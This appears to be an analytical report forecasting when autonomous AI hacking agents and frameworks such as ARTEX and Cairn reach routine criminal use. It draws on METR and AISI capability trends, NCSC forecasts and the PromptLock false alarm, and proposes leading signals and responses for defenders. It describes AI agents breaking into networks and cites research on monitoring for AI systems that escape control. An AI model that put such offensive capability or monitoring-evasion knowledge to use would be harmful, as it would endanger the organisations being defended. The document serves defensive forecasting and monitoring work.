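METR's tasks are mostly general software work, which is only a proxy for breaking into a defended company. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a closer measure, hacking tasks with estimates of how long each takes an expert. It puts the doubling time at 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. METR's results for software imply 4.2 months from the same starting point, so the two kinds of skill seem to improve at similar rates. Replacing 3.6 months with 4.7 would make the forecast date only 2.2 months later.

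The time horizons themselves don't transfer as easily. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at 80 per cent of hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. METR's 27 hours is for a newer model, a 50 per cent success rate and different work. AISI also limits how much computing a model can use on each task, so its estimates understate what the model could do. Its tasks are self-contained and have undefended targets. AISI says its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well it will do against defended systems.

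A team can also forecast without the time horizon by starting from a break-in that a model has already completed. AISI reported the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. Adding 6.5 months for open-weight models and four for adoption gives mid-October 2027 for routine use of agents with that ability. The same limits as before give a range from April 2027 to December 2028. The central date is seven months earlier than the one based on time horizons, mainly because the 108-hour threshold was arbitrary. This forecast still depends on a test network that no security team was watching.

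### Forecasts that were too slow

The model approach can be back-tested because METR published its first trend in March 2025. The time horizon was then about an hour and had been doubling every 7 months. Extending that trend by 20 months gives about 7 hours in November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. The trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months later.

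AISI's estimates went out of date even faster. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for hacking tasks at 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on one unusual model, and leaving out any single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check was useful for past data but couldn't allow for a change of pace.

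It isn't clear how much faster the new pace is. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so they were too easy to show its limit. METR has a similar problem, because as of January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Extrapolation is least reliable for the newest models, which matter most to the forecast.

### How well learning curves forecast costs

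Economists and engineers have tested learning curves much more thoroughly on the cost of technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They repeatedly hid the later data, fitted six rules to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with the hidden data. Wright's law forecast best, narrowly ahead of the rule that costs fall at a steady rate over time.

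That result is somewhat reassuring for a forecaster who has no count of attempts and must use calendar time instead. But it depends on attempts growing steadily, and the number of attacks using agents seems to have jumped in the autumn of 2026.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly errors grow. They treated each technology's cost as a steady trend with random shocks that accumulate, and checked the result against 53 technologies. With m years of past data, the typical error for a forecast τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

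√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast is. With five years of data, the error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. These errors are in the logarithm of cost, so if a one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, a ten-year forecast is wrong by that factor to the fifth power, or about 2.5.

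AISI's hacking trend covers only about two years. By the same formula, a forecast five years ahead would have about 3.4 times the error of a one-year forecast. The true ratio is probably higher, because the formula assumes a constant underlying trend, and the trend for agents has already changed at least once. The cost databases also favor technologies that lasted long enough for someone to record their prices, the same bias that affects lists of famous gun designs. Forecasting agent progress a year or two ahead is reasonable, but a curve that runs to 2035 mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions.

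### The NCSC's forecasts to 2027 and 2028

The NCSC's forecasts are the most useful for comparison because each term it uses for likelihood stands for a fixed range of probabilities. For example, "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent.

The first three judgements below come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. Computer Weekly reported the fourth in June 2026. The last two come from the agency's November 2026 annual review, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*.

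| Judgement | NCSC's term | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027, AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain | 95 to 100% | Happened |
| By 2027, more groups gain AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | 80 to 90% | Happened |
| By 2027, someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25 to 35% | Only in tests |
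| By 2028, attackers use AI to exploit known flaws at scale in the old technology behind critical infrastructure | Likely | 55 to 75% | Open |
| By 2028, a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware | Highly likely | 80 to 90% | Open |
| By 2028, China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 80 to 90% | Open |

The 2025 assessment correctly predicted that attackers would improve, but its most confident judgements were the easiest to satisfy. It gave no figure for how much better attackers would become, so almost any improvement would have matched the forecast.

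The judgement on fully automated attacks was riskier and is harder to score. JadePuffer's agent carried out a real attack, but a person helped it and few people would call the attack advanced. The Astra models had no human help on Zero Energy, but that was a laboratory network. A fully automated attack in 2027 would not prove the NCSC wrong, because events with a 30 per cent chance should happen fairly often. The assessment also warned that technical surprise was likely.

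The June 2026 judgement of "likely" requires widespread exploitation, while a single ransomware attack would satisfy the November judgement of "highly likely", so the change in wording doesn't show growing confidence. News reports can also omit the probability. The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presented a forecast of 80 to 90 per cent as a certainty.

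"By 2028" is also ambiguous, because it could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The headline of the agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, uses the phrase "within two years", which points to November 2028. Both central dates from the model forecasts, October 2027 and May 2028, fall within that period. This is weaker support than it looks, because the forecasts are about different events. One ransomware attack on a water company with outdated software would need much less ability than routine break-ins at well-run companies. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that attackers have already used ARTEX against energy, healthcare and telecommunications organisations. The NCSC's forecast could therefore come true without better models.

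A forecast by an independent researcher shows how quickly a detailed schedule can go out of date. In May 2026, *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) forecast more convincing phishing and faster use of published flaws within six months. It placed criminal services that package agentic workflows, and more attackers able to run campaigns with many steps, 18 to 36 months away, between November 2027 and May 2029.

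ARTEX was public two months later, and a commercial edition existed by mid-November. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking hackers also used Cairn, a rival framework, for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Much of what Koch forecast for his final period had therefore happened within his first. He was more accurate in predicting that ordinary criminals would get packaged tools rather than become elite hackers.

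The forecasts by METR, AISI and Koch all predicted slower progress than occurred, as did the one based on printed guns. This is a good reason to extend a new range further towards early dates than feels natural. The late dates are still worth keeping, because researchers tend to revisit forecasts that events have overtaken, while forecasts that came true later than predicted attract less attention.

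### Stealth, new weaknesses and dependable profit

ARTEX has already reached routine use, the last of the five maturity stages, although no published count shows that ARTEX is repeatable. Further forecasts therefore need other milestones.

Agents have clearly not achieved stealth yet, since frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn are still noisy. But John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that thieves may only need to take something valuable before defenders stop them. Spies who want to stay inside a network for months have more reason to be stealthy. The NCSC thought in 2025 that by 2027 skilled attackers would highly likely be using AI automation to help them evade detection, but that forecast is about experts assisted by AI. Irregular's tests of models working alone found almost no improvement in evasion from one generation to the next, so there is no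 trend from which to calculate a date.

Finding new weaknesses is different because the ability already exists. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC. ABC News reports that in late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70 per cent of websites, which people had found with AI. But there is no good evidence that criminals' agents regularly find new weaknesses.

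Mythos Preview's results date from April 2026. Open-weight models usually take 6 to 7 months to catch up, so they should reach similar hacking ability at about the end of October. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin in November that open-weight models were getting close to the best closed ones. Attackers could therefore begin using new flaws regularly during 2027. In its annual review, the NCSC still expects attackers to use AI more for scaling up existing methods, which makes sense while so many organisations leave known flaws unfixed.

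Dependable profit is the hardest to forecast. There is no public record of how often victims pay after an attack by an agent, and METR's trend is a poor guide to how well agents can collect money. Stealing access to AI models may be the most promising business so far, and it needs no ransom. An agent can check in seconds whether a stolen login works, so this kind of theft could become reliable well before extortion does.

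## Choosing the signals that defenders watch

The forecast based on time horizons ranged from October 2027 to May 2029. A security team can't wait 19 months to learn which date was closer, so it needs earlier evidence. A leading signal is something observable that tends to appear before a project reaches its next maturity stage. The best signals are much more common among projects that go on to mature than among those that don't, and they appear early enough for someone to act on them.

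### Eight signals worth watching

Nobody has tested these signals on a large set of agent projects. The table lists them roughly from earliest to latest, based on the weapon histories and a handful of agent cases.

| Signal | Weapon precedent | Agent counterpart | Who can see it | How early it comes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test benches | The IRA's remote areas, Islamic State's workshops in Mosul | Private practice before real attacks | Police, usually after an arrest | Before the first attack, though outsiders learn of it later | Honest security testing |
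| Manuals for strangers | The FGC-9's step-by-step guide | A guide that assumes no help from the maker | Anyone, if it is public | At least nine months before field use of the FGC-9 | Honest tools need manuals too |
| Shared failure reports | Online groups that test gun designs | Users report failed runs and the maker fixes the cause | Code hosts and forum members | Before reliability improves | A popular tool attracts more complaints |
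| Less dependence on controlled inputs | The FGC-9, which needed no regulated part | Equal success with an open-weight model | Anyone able to test the tool | Before account bans stop working | Honest users who want to keep data private |
| Shorter gaps between versions, with parts reused | The second FGC-9, 13 months after the first | Frequent releases built on earlier code | Code hosts | Uncertain | Minor revisions |
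| Falling cost per attempt | Cheaper 3D printers | Less spent on AI for each break-in | Testing laboratories, model providers | Before attacks become more frequent | Easier targets |
| Use by unrelated groups | FGC-9s in Finland, Britain and Myanmar | The same tool in attacks with different aims | Agencies and security companies | Late, just before routine use | One group known by several names |
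| A move from noisy to quiet operation | Streamers who hid gun prototypes behind video game footage | Fewer alarms for each break-in | Victims with good records | Late | Attackers have moved elsewhere |

A drop in dependence on controlled inputs deserves the most attention because it makes account bans much less useful. A developer's statement that a tool supports open models is weak evidence of such a drop. A tester needs to run the tool with both open and closed models on the same practice servers and compare the success rates.

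Failure reports are most informative when the next version fixes the reported problem. A long list of unanswered complaints suggests an abandoned project.

Shorter gaps between versions are a less reliable signal. Yin and colleagues found only marginal evidence that early timing predicts which armed groups will go on to kill. The gap after the second FGC-9 was also three times as long as the one before it. A short gap should count for more if the new version keeps the parts that worked and replaces one that didn't.

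Criminals, like honest security testers, sometimes practise in private before they attack anyone. Defenders will seldom see this practice in time, so the lack of a public record is very weak evidence that it isn't happening.

Use of the same framework by unrelated groups is strong evidence, but it comes late. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes attackers with distinct motives and methods, whose servers held ARTEX alongside varied sets of other tools. This signal may also become harder to interpret. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers increasingly build new software for each target. Analysts have traditionally linked attacks by the tools used, so they could now mistake one group for several or miss that several groups share a framework.

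An attack tool that starts setting off fewer alarms is hard to notice because alarms also fall when attackers lose interest. Defenders can tell the two apart by looking at break-ins that victims discover in other ways, such as finding their data for sale. If alarms reveal 80 of 100 known break-ins in one quarter and 40 of 100 in the next, attackers are still active and the tool has probably become better at avoiding alarms.

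### Downloads, stars and headlines

Some of the easiest numbers to collect are poor signals. The Liberator's 100,000 downloads in two days led to very little known use. GitHub stars, which users give a project to bookmark it or show approval, are also a poor signal. The FBI estimates that ARTEX gained 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks. CyberStrikeAI had more than 7,400, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), yet the NCSC named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention in November. CyberStrikeAI is also older, and stars accumulate because few people remove them when they stop using a tool.

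Installations visible from the internet are somewhat better evidence, since somebody has at least set the tool up. Cisco Talos found more than 700 installations of PentAGI, another framework. According to The Hacker News, Switzerland's cyber agency said the number of AI agents reachable from the internet had almost doubled since October. Neither figure separates attackers from honest users.

Press attention can jump for reasons unrelated to the tool. The FBI published its alert on ARTEX on Friday 13 November, the day of a nationwide halt to American flights and a day after a widespread Microsoft outage. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking ARTEX to the disruptions, but an article that mentions ARTEX alongside them still adds to a count of ARTEX stories.

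Security vendors also often announce "firsts". Between August 2025 and July 2026, companies announced the first AI-powered ransomware, the first large-scale cyberattack run by AI and the first ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. All three claims could be true, because each company defined its own category. A forecaster who counts them as three steps in a sequence is partly measuring how companies label their findings.

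### PromptLock, a false alarm

In August 2025 the security company ESET found unfamiliar code on VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files. ThaiCERT, a Thai cyber security agency, dates the discovery to 25 August in *PromptLock* (2025). The code used a small open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that could search a victim's files, copy them and encrypt them. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it in a press release dated 27 August as the first AI-powered ransomware (ESET, 2025). ThaiCERT repeated the claim the next day.

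Researchers at New York University then told ESET that the code closely resembled the prototype from their academic study. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during testing without clearly marking its origin, and that it did not work outside the laboratory. ESET updated its report on 3 September, nine days after finding the code.

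ESET's mistake was smaller than some accounts suggest. The company called PromptLock a proof of concept in its original press release and said it had not seen the code in a real attack, but it did not know where the code came from. iTnews nevertheless says ESET had taken PromptLock for working ransomware made by criminals. ESET still maintains that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if the term covers a laboratory prototype. Readers who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that criminals had begun using such software.

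Before the researchers came forward, there were clues that this was not a real attack. The part of the program meant to destroy files seemed unfinished. The payment address had links to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, according to BeyondMachines, so whoever wrote the program probably did not expect to collect a ransom. The address is only suggestive, though, because JadePuffer also gave a doubtful payment address and lost its decryption key in a real attack.

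A named victim was the better test, and PromptLock had none, so it belonged at the demonstration stage. It was useful evidence that a small open-weight model could perform the task, but not of how many criminals were using one to do so.

PromptLock also entered at least one incident database. The OECD notes in its entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), that the software had caused no actual harm, but someone who counts entries without reading them would still include it.

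### Updating the forecast

How much a signal changes a forecast should depend on how much more often it appears in projects that mature than in those that don't. Suppose that a new project has a 10 per cent chance of maturing within a year, and that 60 per cent of the projects that mature publish a manual that strangers can follow, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A project that matures is then six times as likely to publish such a manual as one that doesn't.

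Of the 10 maturing projects, 6 will have such a manual, as will 9 of the other 90. Since 6 of the 15 projects with manuals are maturing, finding a manual raises the probability that a project is maturing from 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

It is quicker to work with odds, the number of maturing projects compared with the number of others:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the signal is if the project is maturing

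Now suppose a second signal appears that, taken alone, is three times more likely in a maturing project than in one that is not maturing. If it is independent of the manual, the probability that the project is maturing rises to 67 per cent. But the second signal might be a set of failure reports from people following the manual. Most projects with a usable manual would attract some of these whether or not they were maturing, so the reports add little to the evidence from the manual. If they are only 1.5 times more likely in a maturing project once the manual is taken into account, the probability rises to 50 per cent.

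| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A manual, worth 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The manual and an independent signal worth 3 | 18 to 9 | 67% |
| The manual and an overlapping signal worth 1.5 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

PromptLock shows how badly overlapping reports can mislead when they are counted separately. A forecaster who starts at 10 per cent and treats ESET's announcement, ThaiCERT's notice and a news story as three independent signals, each of which multiplies the odds by 3, would reach 75 per cent. All three rest on the same files, so the forecaster should have counted them once and stopped at 25 per cent, then lowered the estimate most of the way back to 10 per cent on learning who wrote the code.

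The absence of a signal is also evidence. In the example, 4 of the 10 maturing projects and 81 of the other 90 have no usable manual. If a project goes a year without one, its chance of maturing falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. This inference works only for signals that a defender would expect to see, which rules out private test benches.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A team could start to estimate them by listing 50 old projects from a forum, including forgotten ones, and checking which signals each showed and what became of it. Until then, the team should try a range of values. If seeing the manual multiplies the odds by anything from 3 to 10, the resulting probability is between 25 and 53 per cent.

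### Matching responses to stages

Each maturity stage calls for something different from defenders.

| Stage reached | Response to add | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Find systems that are open to the internet and close those that needn't be | It is cheap and also stops ordinary attackers |
| Repeatable | Measure how long security updates take and speed up the slowest | A reliable tool will find known weaknesses |
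| Reproducible by strangers | Model providers ban abusive accounts, and organisations exchange alerts | The number of users can grow quickly |
| Field use | Isolate affected systems automatically, and report incidents in detail | Other defenders can learn from the first victims |
| Routine use | Update internet-facing systems within hours, and rehearse recovery | Any organisation may be a target |

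Defenders have to begin the slow responses before the stage that makes them urgent. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, and few organisations could cut their update times from weeks to hours in that period. Agent projects can also skip stages, so the table works better as a list of what to have ready by each stage than as a schedule. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC called for updates within hours and also advised exposing less to the internet. Both measures make sense when at least one framework has reached the last row of the table.

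Defenders also need to decide which updates to install first. Koch recommends that company boards track how long updates take, and that staff look beyond a flaw's severity score to whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw and whether they could combine it with others. The FBI's December notice gives similar advice, because agents are good at combining several minor mistakes into a serious break-in. A moderate flaw that leads to a company's customer records may therefore be more urgent than a severe one on an isolated machine.

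Once an attack begins, people may be too slow to stop it. The FBI recommends that systems cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. But a false alarm can lock out an employee or stop a service that customers need, so it makes sense to start by automating actions that staff can reverse in minutes.

Faster updating is also risky, because updates installed in a hurry can break things. Widespread patching appeared to have partly caused recent American outages, according to Johnson's CyberScoop report. The NCSC's technology chief warned organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

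Probabilities help a team decide when such costs are worth paying. Suppose a company expects to lose $30,000 if a project matures, and an emergency weekend of updates would prevent half of that loss. The weekend is worth $1,500 if the project has a 10 per cent chance of maturing, $6,000 at 40 per cent and $10,000 at 67 per cent. If the weekend costs $5,000, the company should wait at 10 per cent and go ahead at 40 per cent.

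### What each observer sees and misses

Model providers see the requests that attackers send them, including failed attempts that no victim notices, but they often can't see whether a break-in succeeded. They also don't see requests to open-weight models that run on other people's computers. OpenAI made the model that PromptLock used, but BeyondMachines points out that the requests never reached OpenAI's servers. A provider that also investigates break-ins can see more. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, covers misuse of its own Gemini models and of other companies' tools.

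Code hosts such as GitHub see new versions and copies of a tool, and public reports of its failures, often before anyone has used it against a victim. They can't see what people do after downloading it, or follow a project that moves to another site.

National agencies can compare cases from many victims, so they are well placed to notice when unrelated groups use the same tool. But they depend on victims coming forward, and their first account may be wrong. The FBI changed its account of the ConnectWise attack within six days, and the version reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins rather than access to customers' systems. A team that had already recorded 2,250 successful break-ins would have had to correct its harm figures and its estimate of the tool's reliability.

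Victims know what they lost and can preserve the attacker's traces. However, one victim can't tell whether the attacker failed against 5 other organisations or 500, so its report is weak evidence of how reliably the attacker succeeds.

Nobody routinely sees attempts, successes and losses together. CrowdStrike's count of nine successes among more than 200 targets was valuable because it covered both attempts and successes. Providers could report attempts, agencies could report confirmed break-ins, and victims could report their losses and how long they took to notice. Even rough totals, published each quarter in the same format, would help forecasters more than another account of a single fast attack.

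A more ambitious proposal comes from research on a different danger, AI systems that escape their operators' control. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 expert interviews and rated 12 observable traces on the feasibility of monitoring them and the value of what they reveal. Public code repositories and incident databases scored high on feasibility but only medium on value. Traffic to the companies that run AI models scored medium on feasibility and high on value. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to look, because advanced agents must keep sending requests to a small number of cloud providers.

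That advantage is smaller for misuse because many attackers are content with cheap open models. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less of what agents do as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

They also rate continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value trace because it is easy to mimic. The FBI, by contrast, lists fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the common characteristics of agents. The two assessments are mostly compatible if speed is considered together with what the attacker does. Any simple program can send requests quickly, but it usually can't diagnose an unfamiliar error and write a suitable correction within seconds. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence of an agent, and an agent's operator can always slow it down.

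Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and industry money, with formal arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data. They describe their methods as exploratory because there has been no confirmed loss-of-control incident to test them on. It would be better to try the idea on misuse first, since there have been enough attacks for a monitoring body to check whether its signals would have given any warning.

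### Removing public frameworks

When criminals adopt a public framework, its owner faces pressure to take it down. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October, saying that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". He or she also promised to stop updating it and move to a closed version. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), Cox then spoke to several people who were still offering copies to anyone. Another article by Cox, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026), takes its title from a refusal to join the withdrawal.

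ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, made the same choice with CyberStrikeAI. It bought the project in late September and withdrew the free version about two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then, users had made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub alone, and some independent copies remained online.

Those who doubt that removal helps can point to both cases. Attackers keep their copies or switch to a rival framework, while honest testers lose a maintained tool. Defenders also lose a public page where they could watch for new versions and failure reports. A copy may itself be dangerous. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it.

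There is still a reasonable case for removal. It ends the owner's updates, so copies should gradually become less effective. Beginners have to find another source and decide whether to trust it. The backdoored copy may deter some criminals, although it is just as likely to catch an honest tester. An owner who continues with a paid version can check who the customers are, but may not.

The best available evidence is more about the effect of publishing a tool than of removing it. Cisco Talos judges that ARTEX's open release and the continued availability of copies "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. This suggests that keeping the tool private would have slowed its spread, but it doesn't show that withdrawing it three months after release did. Most of the visible ARTEX control panels appeared after the withdrawal, but the withdrawal may not have caused this, since the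 tool was already spreading and news coverage was growing.

Late removal is probably worth doing, but its effect is likely to be small and gradual. A developer has much more influence before release, for example by giving the framework only to known security testers. At that point, however, nobody has seen any abuse, and a framework that looks dangerous may attract no one.

A laboratory could partly test this argument by running an unmaintained copy of ARTEX and a maintained rival against recently updated systems every few months. If the end of updates matters, ARTEX's success rate should fall relative to the rival's. Both tools would need to use the same model, because a newer one could hide the decline.

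### Publishing signals without teaching attackers

Publishing a signal can make it less useful. The FBI's December notice warns that attackers may alter some of the traces it describes, and that internet addresses linked to an attack may later pass to innocent users. Such traces are still worth publishing during a wave of attacks, because defenders need to recognise careless attackers quickly, but each should have an expiry date. If a careful group is unknowingly leaving a trace that identifies it, agencies do better to share that trace privately with likely victims.

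Most of the signals in the table are safer to discuss because attackers who hide them hinder their own work. A maker who conceals the manual also keeps it from the strangers meant to use it. Makers who stop sharing failure reports will learn more slowly, as secrecy slowed learning in the IRA and Aum Shinrikyo. If attackers respond to publication by giving up these habits, defenders lose some warning but gain time.

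Faked progress is a greater risk. Someone selling a break-in tool could invent enthusiastic users or release trivial new versions to impress buyers. This would also mislead defenders watching the same forum. A successful test by an independent laboratory or a break-in confirmed by the victim is much harder to fake, so either should change a forecast more than anything the seller publishes.
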